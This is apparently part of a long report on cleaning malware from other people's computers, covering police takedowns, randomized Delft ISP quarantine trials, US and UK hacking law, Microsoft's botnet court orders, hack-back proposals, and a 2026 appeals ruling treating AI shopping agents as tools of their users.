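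It isn't always clear whom to ask for permission. A French bakery may rent space for its website from a German company whose server is in Finland. France might care about the bakery, Finland about the server, and the hosting company about its contract. Requiring every affected country to agree would be slow, and each request would give the criminals another chance to learn of the plan.

Speed isn't a complete answer, though, because police in a country with fewer legal limits could use the same reasoning to enter Dutch or American servers, delete what they considered malicious and inform the owners afterwards. The PlugX method avoids this problem because each country can refuse and the refusal has an effect. It suits malware whose operators are no longer active. For active malware, a standing agreement would probably work better than 34 separate conversations.

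### The operations side by side

The table compares the better-documented operations since the end of 2023. None of the agencies reported damage to an owner's machine, but an owner whose router malfunctioned would have had little reason to suspect that the FBI had caused the problem.

| Operation | Authority | Machines reached | What changed on them | How owners were told | Did the malware return? |
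|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV routers, December 2023 | US court | Hundreds, in the US | Malware deleted, control traffic blocked until restart | By the FBI or internet providers | Not reported |
| PlugX in the US, 2024–25 | Nine US warrants | About 4,258 computers and networks | Malware deleted | By internet providers | Not reported, but infected flash drives remain |
| PlugX elsewhere | National authorities, with French supervision | 5,539 addresses | Malware deleted | Not reported | Not reported, but infected flash drives remain |
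| TP-Link routers, announced April 2026 | US court | Routers in more than 23 states | Settings restored, way in closed | By internet providers | Not reported |
| SocGholish, June 2026 | Police in four countries, legal basis not stated | 14,971 websites and 2,488 computers | Malware and back doors removed | By police and Shadowserver | Unclear |
| Sality, August 2026 | Domain seizures, no warrant announced for the lists | Over 15,000 computers | Malware's contact list altered | Through Shadowserver's partners | It never left |
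| Gootloader, November 2026 | US court and foreign police | Over 100 servers, or 681 websites | Malware removed | Partly through Shadowserver's partners | Too early to tell |

### Whether the results last

Criminal groups often survive these operations. In 2023, the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced action in seven countries against QakBot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers. Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame* (2026) records that police had to target QakBot again in May 2025. Police also took down servers used by StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026 and dismantled another 102 five months later.

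State hackers are at least as persistent. In January 2024 the Justice Department neutralized a GRU-controlled network of hundreds of routers. The GRU's campaign against TP-Link routers dates back to at least that year. Some attackers also resist during an operation. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes how hackers working for a Beijing company tried and failed to stop the FBI from dismantling a botnet of more than 200,000 devices.

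SocGholish could well rebuild too. The blog Security Point Break (2026) passed on a warning from the security company Proofpoint that earlier targets of Operation Endgame had rebuilt after being disrupted. The blog also noted that the takedown did not include the service that steered visitors toward SocGholish.

However, a group can rebuild using entirely new machines, so its return does not show that the cleaned ones were reinfected. Showing that would require checking the same machines later. The closest thing to such a check is in the FBI's November warning, where the FBI reported 1,509 SocGholish sites "still active" from April to July 2026, about a tenth of the number police cleaned. But that period starts two months before the clean-up, so the count could include sites that police then cleaned for good, sites they missed, and sites that the criminals infected afterwards.

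The large totals in these announcements should be read with care for a similar reason. CircleID notes that the 11 million addresses linked to Sality, and the peak of up to a million infected machines, cover Sality's whole history. CrowdStrike had only about 15,000 machines to isolate. An agency overstates the threat at the time of an operation if it sets its results beside the historical total, but reporting only the machines it cleaned leaves out the ones it missed.

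Better measurement would not be especially difficult. Infected Sality machines now report to CrowdStrike's servers, so the company can see how many disappear each month as owners clean them or throw them away. PlugX allows a more useful comparison, between the ten countries that sent the removal command and about two dozen others that asked for the records of infected networks but did not take part in the removal. If the number of infected addresses fell much faster in the ten, the command probably made the difference. If it fell equally fast in both groups, most of the decline may have come from notification and the replacement of old computers. The comparison would be rough because the countries chose which group to be in, but it would be better evidence of lasting results than another count of commands sent.

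## Controlled trials: quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider can keep an infected machine from attacking other people by restricting the customer's connection, without changing anything on the machine. Researchers at Delft University of Technology compared customers whom a provider quarantined with customers it only emailed or told nothing. The police operations lack this kind of comparison. Quarantine led to a larger share of clean machines in every comparison, 18 to 39 percentage points more than telling customers nothing. But many customers who were told nothing also ended up with clean machines, so the raw success rate of a quarantine greatly overstates its effect.

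Internet providers are well placed to act because they know which customer is using an address and their networks connect most infected home devices. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues traced 96 million addresses that had shown signs of Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and routers, and found nearly 88 percent of them on consumer broadband networks.

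### From detection to release

The provider in the Delft studies usually learned of infections from outside sources. Shadowserver sent it a daily list of addresses on its network that had contacted a sinkhole or attacked a decoy machine. The provider looked up the customer behind each address and moved that customer's connection into a walled garden. Customers who then tried to browse the web saw a page that explained the infection and how to deal with it. The provider emailed them the same text.

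Çetin, Altena and colleagues (2018), in *Let Me Out!*, describe this provider's walled garden as strict. Customers could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking, Microsoft's updates and antivirus tools. A leaky walled garden blocks known malicious destinations and leaves everything else open. It disrupts customers much less, but it would probably do little against Mirai, which scans random addresses for new victims.

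Customers could leave quarantine in three ways. They could fill in a form saying what they had done about the infection, which restored the connection at once. Even an empty form worked, according to *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021). After two quarantines within 30 days, the form no longer worked, and the customer had to persuade the provider's security staff, who might ask for evidence such as a virus scan log. Customers who did neither got their connection back after 30 days.

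The provider exempted business and mobile customers from quarantine and did not start quarantines at weekends. Staff also kept ransomware victims online, because the victims already knew about the infection and might need the internet to recover their files.

The provider worked only on its own network. It couldn't see inside the home and often didn't know which device was infected, so it left the repair to the customer, who could easily get it wrong. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) warns that trying to remove malware can destroy data or leave a computer unusable. It adds that nothing short of erasing the drive and reinstalling everything is sure to remove some malware, and that even this sometimes fails.

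### Industry advice and the customer's contract

The document by Livingood and colleagues of the American provider Comcast is also known as RFC 6561. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as non-binding advice. It recommends that providers look for infections without exposing customers' personal information or blocking legitimate traffic, and that they combine several sources of evidence to avoid accusing the wrong customer.

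But the malware can do damage while the provider checks. The document advises providers who are in doubt to tell the customer that there is an infection. That is sensible for a warning, because a mistaken email wastes only a few minutes of the customer's time. Quarantine needs better evidence, since a mistake would disconnect the whole household from the internet.

M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam and malware, says in its guidance on walled gardens that providers must make the conditions for entering and leaving one clear enough for subscribers to understand.

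A provider's authority to quarantine comes from its contract with the customer, much like a host's or model provider's authority to stop an AI agent. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) explains that the Delft researchers needed no extra consent for one of their studies because the provider was acting within its existing terms. It adds that other network operators can do the same only if their contracts allow it. Customers have at least agreed to such terms in advance, whereas the owners of the Exchange servers had no such agreement with the FBI. But this is a weak form of consent, because few people sign up for broadband with quarantine in mind.

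### What 1,208 quarantined customers did

The 2018 study followed 1,208 customers through 1,736 quarantines between April and October 2017. Most had malware on ordinary PCs, though 275 had Mirai. Çetin and colleagues counted a customer as clean if Shadowserver did not report the same infection again within 30 days of release. By that measure, 73 percent got clean during their first quarantine, including 4 percent who later caught the same malware again. About half of those quarantined a second time got clean during that quarantine.

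Two thirds of the customers used the form to release themselves from their first quarantine. Of these, 71 percent were clean, compared with 75 percent of those whom staff released, which suggests that most had not simply clicked through without doing anything. Staff checks therefore seem to add little, although customers who turned to the staff may have had infections that were harder to remove. The 42 customers who stayed in quarantine for the full 30 days had the highest cleanup rate, at 86 percent. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested that Microsoft's automatic updates, which still worked in quarantine, might have removed the malware.

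Most quarantines lasted less than a day. A few customers learned to get out without fixing anything. Among customers who released themselves from a second quarantine, those who were still infected had typically stayed less than four hours, while those who were no longer infected had stayed about eight. Three customers were quarantined seven times in six months.

The type of malware also made a difference. All 21 customers with Gozi, a program that steals banking details, removed it within 30 days. The 34 with Sality were quarantined 63 times, nearly twice each, compared with an average of 1.4 times for all customers. The Sality result is discouraging for CrowdStrike's 2026 operation, which left removal to owners.

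This study had no comparison group, and some of the 73 percent would probably have got clean without a quarantine.

### The Mirai trial

The next study did have a comparison group. It covered 220 customers with Mirai infections, but the provider had quarantined 97 of them before the trial began. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned the other 123 to three groups. The provider quarantined 40, emailed 40 and told 43 nothing for two weeks.

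The researchers then looked for signs of Mirai in Shadowserver's reports, on decoy devices and at unused internet addresses, where Mirai's random scanning shows up. An infected device can go quiet for a few days, so they kept looking for three weeks after the two-week trial period. If they saw signs of Mirai from a customer's connection again in that time, they counted the connection as never having been clean.

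After 14 days, 92 percent of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77 percent of those who got an email and 74 percent of those who heard nothing. Of every 100 quarantined customers, about 74 would therefore have been clean without any help, and quarantine accounts for 18 more. A provider that reported only the 92 percent would make quarantine look about five times as effective as it was.

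If the provider had done nothing, 26 of the 100 would still have been infected after two weeks. Quarantine reduced that to eight, a drop of about 70 percent.

The groups were small. The percentages correspond to about 37 clean customers out of 40 in quarantine and 32 out of 43 in the group told nothing. With a standard 95 percent margin of error, the true gain could be between 3 and 33 percentage points. Quarantine very probably helped, but the trial was too small to show how much.

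Clean-up rates also leave out part of the benefit. The typical infection lasted 26 hours in the quarantined group and 66 hours in the group told nothing. A strict walled garden also blocks nearly all of a device's attacks on strangers as soon as the quarantine starts, even if the customer does nothing for a week. For the people under attack, that may matter more than whether the device is clean two weeks later.

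### Malware that a restart removes

Many untreated devices got clean largely because Mirai sits in working memory and disappears when someone switches the device off. Among customers who received no warning, more than a third of infections showed up only once or twice and were gone within an hour. On the provider's business network, where customers probably restart their equipment less often, only 58 percent of infections cleared up without a warning.

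Restarting a device does not fix the weakness that let Mirai infect it. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back online. Mirai reinfected six of them within an hour, including a router in under two minutes. But only 5 of the 97 customers quarantined before the trial showed signs of Mirai again over the following five months.

The researchers found no satisfactory explanation. Some customers may have left the device unplugged, or reset their router in a way that hid the device from the internet. But most devices also stayed clean in the group whose owners received no warning.

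Quarantined customers often misunderstood the problem. About a third said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. Around 40 percent said they had disconnected a device, which stops the attacks even if the owner doesn't understand why.

These results may not apply to malware that survives a restart, and researchers had already reported the first such malware for home devices by 2018. Çetin and colleagues expected clean-up rates to fall as more of it appeared. The earlier study of PC infections is more relevant to persistent malware, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the quarantine contributed.

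### Customers with vulnerable servers

The largest comparison involved 1,688 customers whose devices were vulnerable but not necessarily infected. An attacker could bounce traffic off these devices to overwhelm somebody else's website. This posed little risk to the owners themselves, so they may have had little reason to act on a warning.

The provider's staff, not the researchers, assigned these customers to groups through their usual routine, which was close to random. Each Thursday, staff took the addresses from Wednesday's Shadowserver report and quarantined customers until the walled garden, which held 100, was full. They emailed others until they reached a rough quota and did not notify the rest.

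Of the 247 customers whom the provider only quarantined, 87 percent fixed the problem, compared with 75 percent of the 169 it only emailed and 53 percent of the 1,000 who received no warning. Quarantine therefore raised the share of customers who fixed the problem by about 33 percentage points compared with no warning.

The 53 percent is probably too high. Almost 30 percent of the customers who heard nothing appeared in the reports only once, perhaps because someone had briefly connected a device at a friend's house. The study counts such a device as fixed when it disappears. Fewer than 1 percent of the notified customers appeared only once, since a device that is always online is more likely to turn up in a Wednesday report. Çetin and colleagues conclude that warnings helped more than the figures show. That is likely, but the difference in one-time appearances also means that the groups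 were less alike than proper random assignment would have made them.

About 16 percent of the notified customers told the provider they did not want to change their settings. Some used these settings to play games with friends, and one needed them to check a home security camera remotely. Unlike the owner of an infected machine, these customers had a use for the settings that endangered other people.

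### Did following the advice matter?

In 2019 Rodríguez and colleagues ran another randomized trial, with 177 customers who had Mirai or related malware on their devices. Because of a mail server fault, the provider never sent the emails meant for 43 customers, so the researchers moved those customers to the group that was told nothing. That left only 16 people in the email group, all of them customers of the provider's smaller subsidiary.

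The researchers interviewed 95 of the 177 by phone. Among these, 90 percent of the quarantined customers were no longer infected after two weeks, compared with 73 percent of those who got an email and 51 percent of those who were not notified.

The notice asked customers to find the infected device, change its password, restart it, reset the router and change the router's password. In the interviews, 92 percent of the notified customers reported taking at least one of these steps, but only 24 percent reported all five. Following all the advice made a customer about 32 percent more likely to get rid of the infection than following none. This estimate has weak statistical support and depends on what customers remembered or were willing to admit.

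The notice had a stronger effect than the steps it recommended. Many customers found their own solution, such as unplugging the device or no longer using it, and one took it to a recycling center. In the earlier Mirai trial, a clearer notice had also made little difference. Of the customers who received it, 92 percent got rid of the infection, compared with 88 percent of those who received the old one, a gap too small to rule out chance. For this kind of malware, getting customers' attention seems to matter more than improving the instructions.

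Other malware on the home network cut the chance of a clean result by about 54 percent. The researchers also counted a customer as still infected if any device in the home showed signs of malware, so someone who had cleaned one of two infected cameras was recorded as a failure.

### Whether an email is enough

The table sets the three comparisons side by side. The numbers in brackets are the customers in each group.

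| Comparison | Told nothing | Emailed | Quarantined | Gain over silence | Gain over email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2017–18 | 74% (43) | 77% (40) | 92% (40) | 18 points | 15 points |
| Vulnerable servers, 2017 | 53% (1,000) | 75% (169) | 87% (247) | 33 points | 12 points |
| Mirai and relatives, 2019 | 51% (45) | 73% (11) | 90% (39) | 39 points | 17 points |

In the first Mirai trial, email worked no better than sending nothing, while in the other two comparisons it did about 22 points better. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first trial had only about 40 people in each group. Its margin of error runs from 15 points worse than sending nothing to 22 points better, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The 2019 result for email depends on 11 people and deserves little weight. The much larger server study is the best evidence that email helps.

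An email notice probably helps only when people read it. In the first Mirai trial, eight of the 16 email recipients the researchers interviewed remembered getting the message, compared with nine of the 11 in 2019. Some customers took the message for a scam. An email from a customer's own provider is more believable than one from a stranger, so police have good reason to send their notices to victims through providers.

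Quarantine beat email by 12 to 17 points in all three comparisons. The groups were small, so the close agreement is partly luck, but a provider can reasonably expect a gain of roughly that size from the extra effort of quarantine.

The studies behind this estimate all seem to have taken place at the same Dutch provider between 2017 and 2019, judging by the researchers' descriptions. The 97 customers quarantined before the Mirai trial were probably also among the 275 Mirai cases in the 2018 study, so the trial and that study are not fully independent. The customers may also have been unusually capable. In 2019, about a third of those interviewed thought the infected device was a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. Someone who has built their own home automation system will probably find it easier to clean an infected device than someone who bought a camera and forgot about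 it.

### What quarantine costs

The 1,736 quarantines in the 2018 study produced more than 4,500 forms, emails and help desk contacts, or about 2.6 per quarantine. More than a quarter of the customers asked for extra help, and 7 percent wanted to pay for a technician. In the Mirai trial, 21 of the 40 quarantined customers contacted the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who only got an email.

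About 10 percent of the customers in the 2018 study complained about losing service, and 3 percent threatened to leave the provider. The angriest were often small businesses on cheaper household connections. Shops and restaurants could not take card payments, and two owners said they had to close until the provider restored the connection. One of the businesses was a small medical clinic. The provider had a rule against quarantining business customers, but it had no record that these customers were businesses.

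A walled garden also cuts off everyone in the home because of one infected device. Some customers in the server study could not work, and others who were traveling lost access to backups stored at home. The security staff did not work at weekends, so a customer who on a Friday evening became unable to use the form might have to wait until Monday.

Emergency calls are a more serious concern. The Delft researchers' descriptions of the permitted websites do not mention telephone service or medical alarms. A provider may be able to keep its own telephone service running during a quarantine, but an alarm or calling app that needs the open internet would probably stop working in a strict walled garden. A provider would need to check this before quarantining anyone, because a customer might otherwise discover the problem only in an emergency.

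Providers sometimes seem to have quarantined the wrong people. In a few cases in the 2018 study, a paid technician found no infection and sent the customer back to the provider to report a mistake, which kept the customer offline for longer. The technicians may have missed the malware, and these cases don't show how often providers were wrong. Customers could also misidentify the infected device. One disconnected a camera and went back into quarantine because the infection was on a video recorder.

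### What else providers can do

Besides using quarantine, a provider can close ports, the numbered channels through which a device accepts connections. It can do this for all its customers at once through the settings of the routers it supplies. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helped to close the ports that Mirai used. They compared Mirai infections at 342 providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020.

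More than three quarters of the providers had fewer of these ports open over time, but the researchers found no significant effect on infections. In slides about the study, Noroozian and colleagues suggest that newer versions of Mirai were infecting devices in other ways. They still think closing ports is worthwhile, because there might otherwise have been more infections.

General clean-up work was more clearly associated with fewer infections. The quarter of providers that had most reduced other malware on home devices had 48 percent lower Mirai infection rates than the quarter that had reduced it least. For malware on ordinary computers, the difference was 29 percent. This was not a trial, and providers that clean up thoroughly may also have more careful customers or supply better routers, for example. The data also don't distinguish what a provider did from what its customers did themselves.

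Few providers had set up walled gardens by the time of the Delft studies. A provider that quarantines customers pays for the staff and may lose angry customers to competitors that don't, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks. Çetin and colleagues suggested that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

Customers may be more willing to accept help than providers fear. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2023) surveyed 27 providers in Japan and 328 members of the public. Neither group prioritized securing home devices. But the individuals wanted providers to filter out more malicious traffic and were willing to pay for it, while the providers wanted to help but seemed to lack effective technology. However, paying for a filter is easier to accept than losing a connection,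 and the survey doesn't show how many of those individuals would accept quarantine.

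## Statutes and cases: what private parties may do

A private person who enters a stranger's computer, even to repair it, very probably breaks the law in the United States and Britain. A volunteer or a security company usually has neither a contract with the owner nor a warrant. Companies can instead ask a civil court for an order against the attacker's infrastructure. Several members of Congress have proposed giving companies more freedom. A 2026 ruling on AI agents suggests that someone who sends an agent to make the repair remains responsible for the entry.

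### A prison sentence for a repair

In June 1998 Max Butler, a security consultant, released a worm that closed a known flaw in widely used domain name software. Poulsen (2001), in *Eighteen months for 'White Hat' Hacker*, reports that it spread to hundreds of computers belonging to the US military and its contractors within a few days. It also left a secret back door on each one. Butler told the judge that he had felt he was in a race to close the holes before people with worse intentions could use them.

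Butler pleaded guilty to one felony count of unauthorized access that recklessly caused damage, according to Reuters' *Ex-FBI Computer Informant Pleads Guilty to Hacking* (2000). The judge sentenced Butler to 18 months in prison, ordered $60,000 in restitution, and stressed the need to deter others. Butler said from jail, "I had good intentions overall" (Poulsen, *Max Vision begins 18-month term*, 2001).

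The back door makes Butler a poor example of someone who intervenes only to help, and it may have made the sentence harsher. But the offense Butler admitted does not require malice, so a more careful programmer could face the same charge.

### What the US statute prohibits

The charge was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. The table lists the U.S. Code offenses that an intruder trying to help is most likely to commit.

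| What the intervener does | Longest prison term for a first offense |
|---|---|
| Intentionally enters a computer without authorization and obtains information from it | One year, or five in aggravated cases, for example if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Knowingly sends a program or command and so intentionally causes damage without authorization | Ten years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise one, and more if someone is badly hurt |
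| Intentionally enters without authorization and recklessly causes damage | Five years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise one |
| Intentionally enters without authorization and causes damage and loss, even without being reckless | One year |

The listed harms include at least $5,000 in losses within a year, interference with medical care, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. A counter-worm that damaged the machines it reached would meet the ten-computer threshold almost immediately.

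A volunteer who gets into the accounting firm's server through the intruder's web shell and looks through its files has probably already committed an offense, because they entered without authorization and obtained information. Deleting the web shell could also count as damage, meaning impaired integrity or availability, which the FBI also cited in its Exchange application. The volunteer could reasonably argue that removing malware restores the server's integrity, but that would not excuse the entry, and the argument would fail if the repair also broke the firm's website.

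The firm could sue as well. Loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing the damage, so a firm that paid a consultant $6,000 to find out what the volunteer had done could pass the $5,000 threshold even if the repair had worked.

The statute has no exception for private people with good motives. It does make an exception for "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but the agency still needs authority from another source, such as a warrant. The exception does not mention foreign police, so its wording would not cover the Dutch police if any of the websites they cleaned in June 2026 were on American servers.

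But prosecutors can decline to bring a case. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined to include the "correction" of a security flaw. The researcher must act solely for that purpose, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to make that type of device or service safer. Someone who fixed a single router while studying a flaw might qualify. Alexey, who changed the settings on more than 100,000 MikroTik routers by his own count, would have had more trouble showing that this was research. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it does not stop a router's owner from suing.

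The department's advice to victims of an attack is much more cautious. Its 2015 guidance, quoted in Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance On Cyber Incidents*, warned them not to access or impair another system that seemed to be involved, because this was likely illegal "regardless of motive". In 2018 the department listed what victims could do without touching the other person's computer: tell the police, contact the administrator of the network the attack came from, and block the traffic or close the ports the intruder was using.

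British law is similar. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, knowingly gaining unauthorized access to a computer is an offense punishable by up to two years in prison. An unauthorized act carries up to ten years if the person intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one. The Act as passed contained no defense of good motive. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal, grown suspicious of the website and tested whether it was secure. The judge expressed regret but fined him £400.

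### Necessity, defense of property and nuisance

An intervener might try to rely on several defenses that judges developed long before computers existed. Butler's case did not test them, because Butler pleaded guilty.

Necessity excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. The defendant must generally show that the harm was imminent and that no reasonable lawful alternative existed. The defense could cover breaking into a stranger's server, since it depends on the danger and not on the owner's fault. The argument would be fairly good if an infected server were jamming a hospital's emergency line and nobody with control over it could be reached. It would be weak if the infection had lasted months, because the intervener would have had time to call the owner, the hosting company or the police. In 2001, the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts could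 recognize a necessity defense when a statute does not provide for one.

A related rule applies in civil cases. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that a ship's crew had acted prudently by keeping it tied to a dock during a storm, but made the ship's owner pay for the damage to the dock. By the same reasoning, an intervener might be allowed to enter a server in an emergency but would have to pay for anything that broke. The rule is a defense only to a trespass claim under state law, and would not prevent a federal prosecution.

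Defense of property allows people to use reasonable force to stop someone from unlawfully interfering with what they own. In *The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh argued that this defense may be available even though the hacking statute does not mention it. Judges recognized such defenses when they made most criminal law, and many statutes have never listed them. Orin Kerr, another law professor, replied on the same blog in *More on the "Hacking Back" Defense* that defense of property is rare in federal court and, if it exists there as a general rule, does not cover computer intrusions.

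Kerr's view is safer to rely on, because a defendant who relied on Volokh's would be asking a court to apply the defense in a new setting. Even if Volokh is right, the defense fits someone who strikes back at an attacker better than a volunteer who enters the accounting firm's server. The firm has not attacked anyone, and a volunteer whose own computers are safe is not protecting their own property.

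The old right to abate a nuisance fits the firm's situation better. If a neighbor's blocked drain floods your cellar, you may in some circumstances go onto the neighbor's land to clear the drain. You must usually ask the neighbor first unless it is an emergency, and do no more than the problem requires. The right applies even if the neighbor did nothing malicious, which makes the drain a good comparison for an infected server.

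But nuisance law mainly protects people's use of land, and the right belongs to the person suffering the nuisance, so it would not help a merely concerned volunteer. The right is also a defense to a civil claim and does not authorize a federal crime. Huang (2014) discusses this limited right of self-help but thinks the hacking statute probably gives people no privilege to defend their property. Huang wanted Congress to create one for victims of cyberattacks, because legal uncertainty was deterring legitimate security professionals from using the full range of defenses.

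### Court orders for private companies

Microsoft acted lawfully against botnets by suing the people who ran them, usually as unnamed defendants because it did not know their names. It argued that they had broken the hacking statute, misused its trademarks and harmed its customers. It then asked the judge for a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, who could otherwise have moved the botnet to new servers before the hearing.

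Federal court rules permit such an order only if the applicant shows that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side could be heard, and explains why it should not have to give notice. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days, but the judge can extend it. The judge then holds a hearing at which the defendants may object, though botnet operators rarely appear.

In the first case, in February 2010, a federal court in Virginia ordered the company that ran the .com registry to cut off 277 domain names used by the spam botnet Waledac. In 2011 Microsoft obtained an order against another spam botnet, Rustock, and US marshals helped it seize command servers from hosting companies in several cities. In both cases Microsoft acted against the attacker's infrastructure and left the malware on the victims' computers, much as the FBI did at first with Coreflood.

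Microsoft went further in 2013 against Citadel, which stole banking passwords and stopped infected computers from reaching antivirus websites. Its replacement servers sent the infected machines new settings that removed the block. This helped owners clean their machines, but a private company was changing how malware behaved on strangers' computers. The Swiss researcher Roman Hüssy, who ran the security site abuse.ch, complained that Microsoft had also seized hundreds of domain names that he had already pointed at his own sinkhole. He had been using them to report infections to internet providers and response teams.

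A civil order is a better safeguard than an intervener's own judgment because the company has to give its name, present evidence under oath and, in most cases, offer security to pay for wrongful harm. But only companies with good lawyers can readily use this route, and they choose which botnets to pursue. A judge who hears only from the company may also miss something important.

### The No-IP seizure

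That happened in June 2014. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gave customers a fixed name for a computer whose internet address kept changing. People used it to reach home security cameras and small office servers. Criminals also used it to stay in contact with computers infected by two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus.

Microsoft sued the malware's suspected authors and Vitalwerks, which ran No-IP and which Microsoft accused of failing to control abuse. A federal judge in Nevada granted Microsoft's order on June 26, before Vitalwerks knew about the case. Four days later Microsoft took control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains. It planned to block about 18,000 names that it had linked to malware and let traffic to the other names through.

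Microsoft's system failed to pass on much of the legitimate traffic. No-IP said the seizure disrupted more than four million names belonging to about 1.8 million customers. If that is right, Microsoft was targeting fewer than one in 200 of them. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had fixed the problem within a day, but No-IP said many customers were still cut off. Microsoft returned the domains within days. In the settlement that July, it accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved in the malware and said it regretted the inconvenience to customers.

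The seizure did hurt some attackers. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky estimated that it affected at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups his company was following. But No-IP said it had an abuse team that would have blocked the names if Microsoft had asked. A judge who had heard from No-IP could have tested that claim and asked whether Microsoft's servers could carry millions of other people's traffic. Secrecy made sense against the criminals, who might have fled, but much less against No-IP, an established company with an office in Nevada.

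### Proposals to permit more

Some lawmakers want private parties to be able to act without going to court first. Representative Tom Graves of Georgia introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version became law. The bill would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defense to prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's activity. They would have had to notify an FBI-led task force first. Victims could still have faced civil lawsuits, and the bill's protection would have expired after two years.

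The bill would have done little for the victims attacked through the accounting firm's server. It did not cover intrusive or remote access to an intermediary's computer, meaning one that an attacker had used but did not own, and the firm's server was such a computer. The exclusion would have protected innocent owners, but because attackers commonly work through other people's machines, it would also have kept victims out of many of the computers they most wanted to enter.

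The Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, a bill introduced in 2025 by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would let the president license private parties to seize the people and property of foreign cybercriminals. It would revive letters of marque, which governments once issued to license private ships to capture enemy vessels and which the US Constitution still lets Congress grant. License holders would have to post a bond. The bill covers only action outside the United States and is aimed at criminals' property, so it would be a poor fit for a compromised server that belongs to an innocent foreign business.

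In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the White House promises incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. But a strategy cannot amend a criminal statute, so companies still need a court order, the consent of someone entitled to give it, or a government partner with its own legal authority.

Supporters of a broader right to act argue that a company under attack often sees the intruder's traffic before anyone else and can respond within minutes, whereas investigators may need weeks to get a warrant and have far more cases than they can handle. Glosson proposed permitting active defense but making defenders pay for harm to third parties. This liability would give a company a reason to be careful and compensate an innocent owner whose server the company broke. It would work only if the owner found out who had been on the server and the company could afford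 to pay.

Critics reply that defenders will often hit the wrong machine. Aspen Digital points out that even a defender who correctly identifies the attacker may damage uninvolved connected systems or provoke retaliation. If the attacker works for a foreign government, a company could start a dispute that its own government has to handle. Private action could also destroy evidence or warn criminals the police were already watching.

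The critics have the better case on repairing innocent people's machines. A company can already block an attack at the edge of its own network as quickly as it could by entering the other machine, which weakens the supporters' best argument, speed. Entering the machine mostly gives the company evidence or protects other people, and a court can usually weigh those benefits with less urgency.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AI agents

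Software agents that choose their own steps raise the question of who has entered a computer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on August 4, 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional AI assistant can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not welcome on its site, tried to block it, and sued in November 2025. A lower court barred the assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit lifted that ban.

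The ruling depended on how the assistant worked, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser ran on the user's computer and fetched pages from Amazon. The assistant sent screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions on what to do next but never contacted Amazon's servers.

The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not. The assistant could not count as the one accessing them, because the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person. The judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They added that courts should read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, and worried that Amazon's reading could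 turn ordinary users into criminals.

An earlier case had seemed to favor Amazon. In 2016 the same court held that Facebook could shut out a company called Power Ventures even though Facebook's users had given the company their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the 2016 decision concentrated on permission and assumed that Power Ventures was the one gaining access.

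The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling right both legally and technically. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, was less sure. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), he warned that a software provider could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become legally responsible for the access. He also asked why the law should not support a site owner who had clearly told AI agents to stay out.

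The ruling is narrow because the judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and they left open other claims, including torts. They also noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. On September 10 the court turned down Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

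### Sending one agent to stop another

Suppose a company finds that an agent on a stranger's server is attacking its website, and sends its own agent to break into the server and shut the attacker down. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the company's agent is a tool, and it is the company that gains access. Calling the intrusion the agent's decision would be a poor defense if the company had told it to enter that server. The stranger's permission would matter as much as if an employee had broken in manually.

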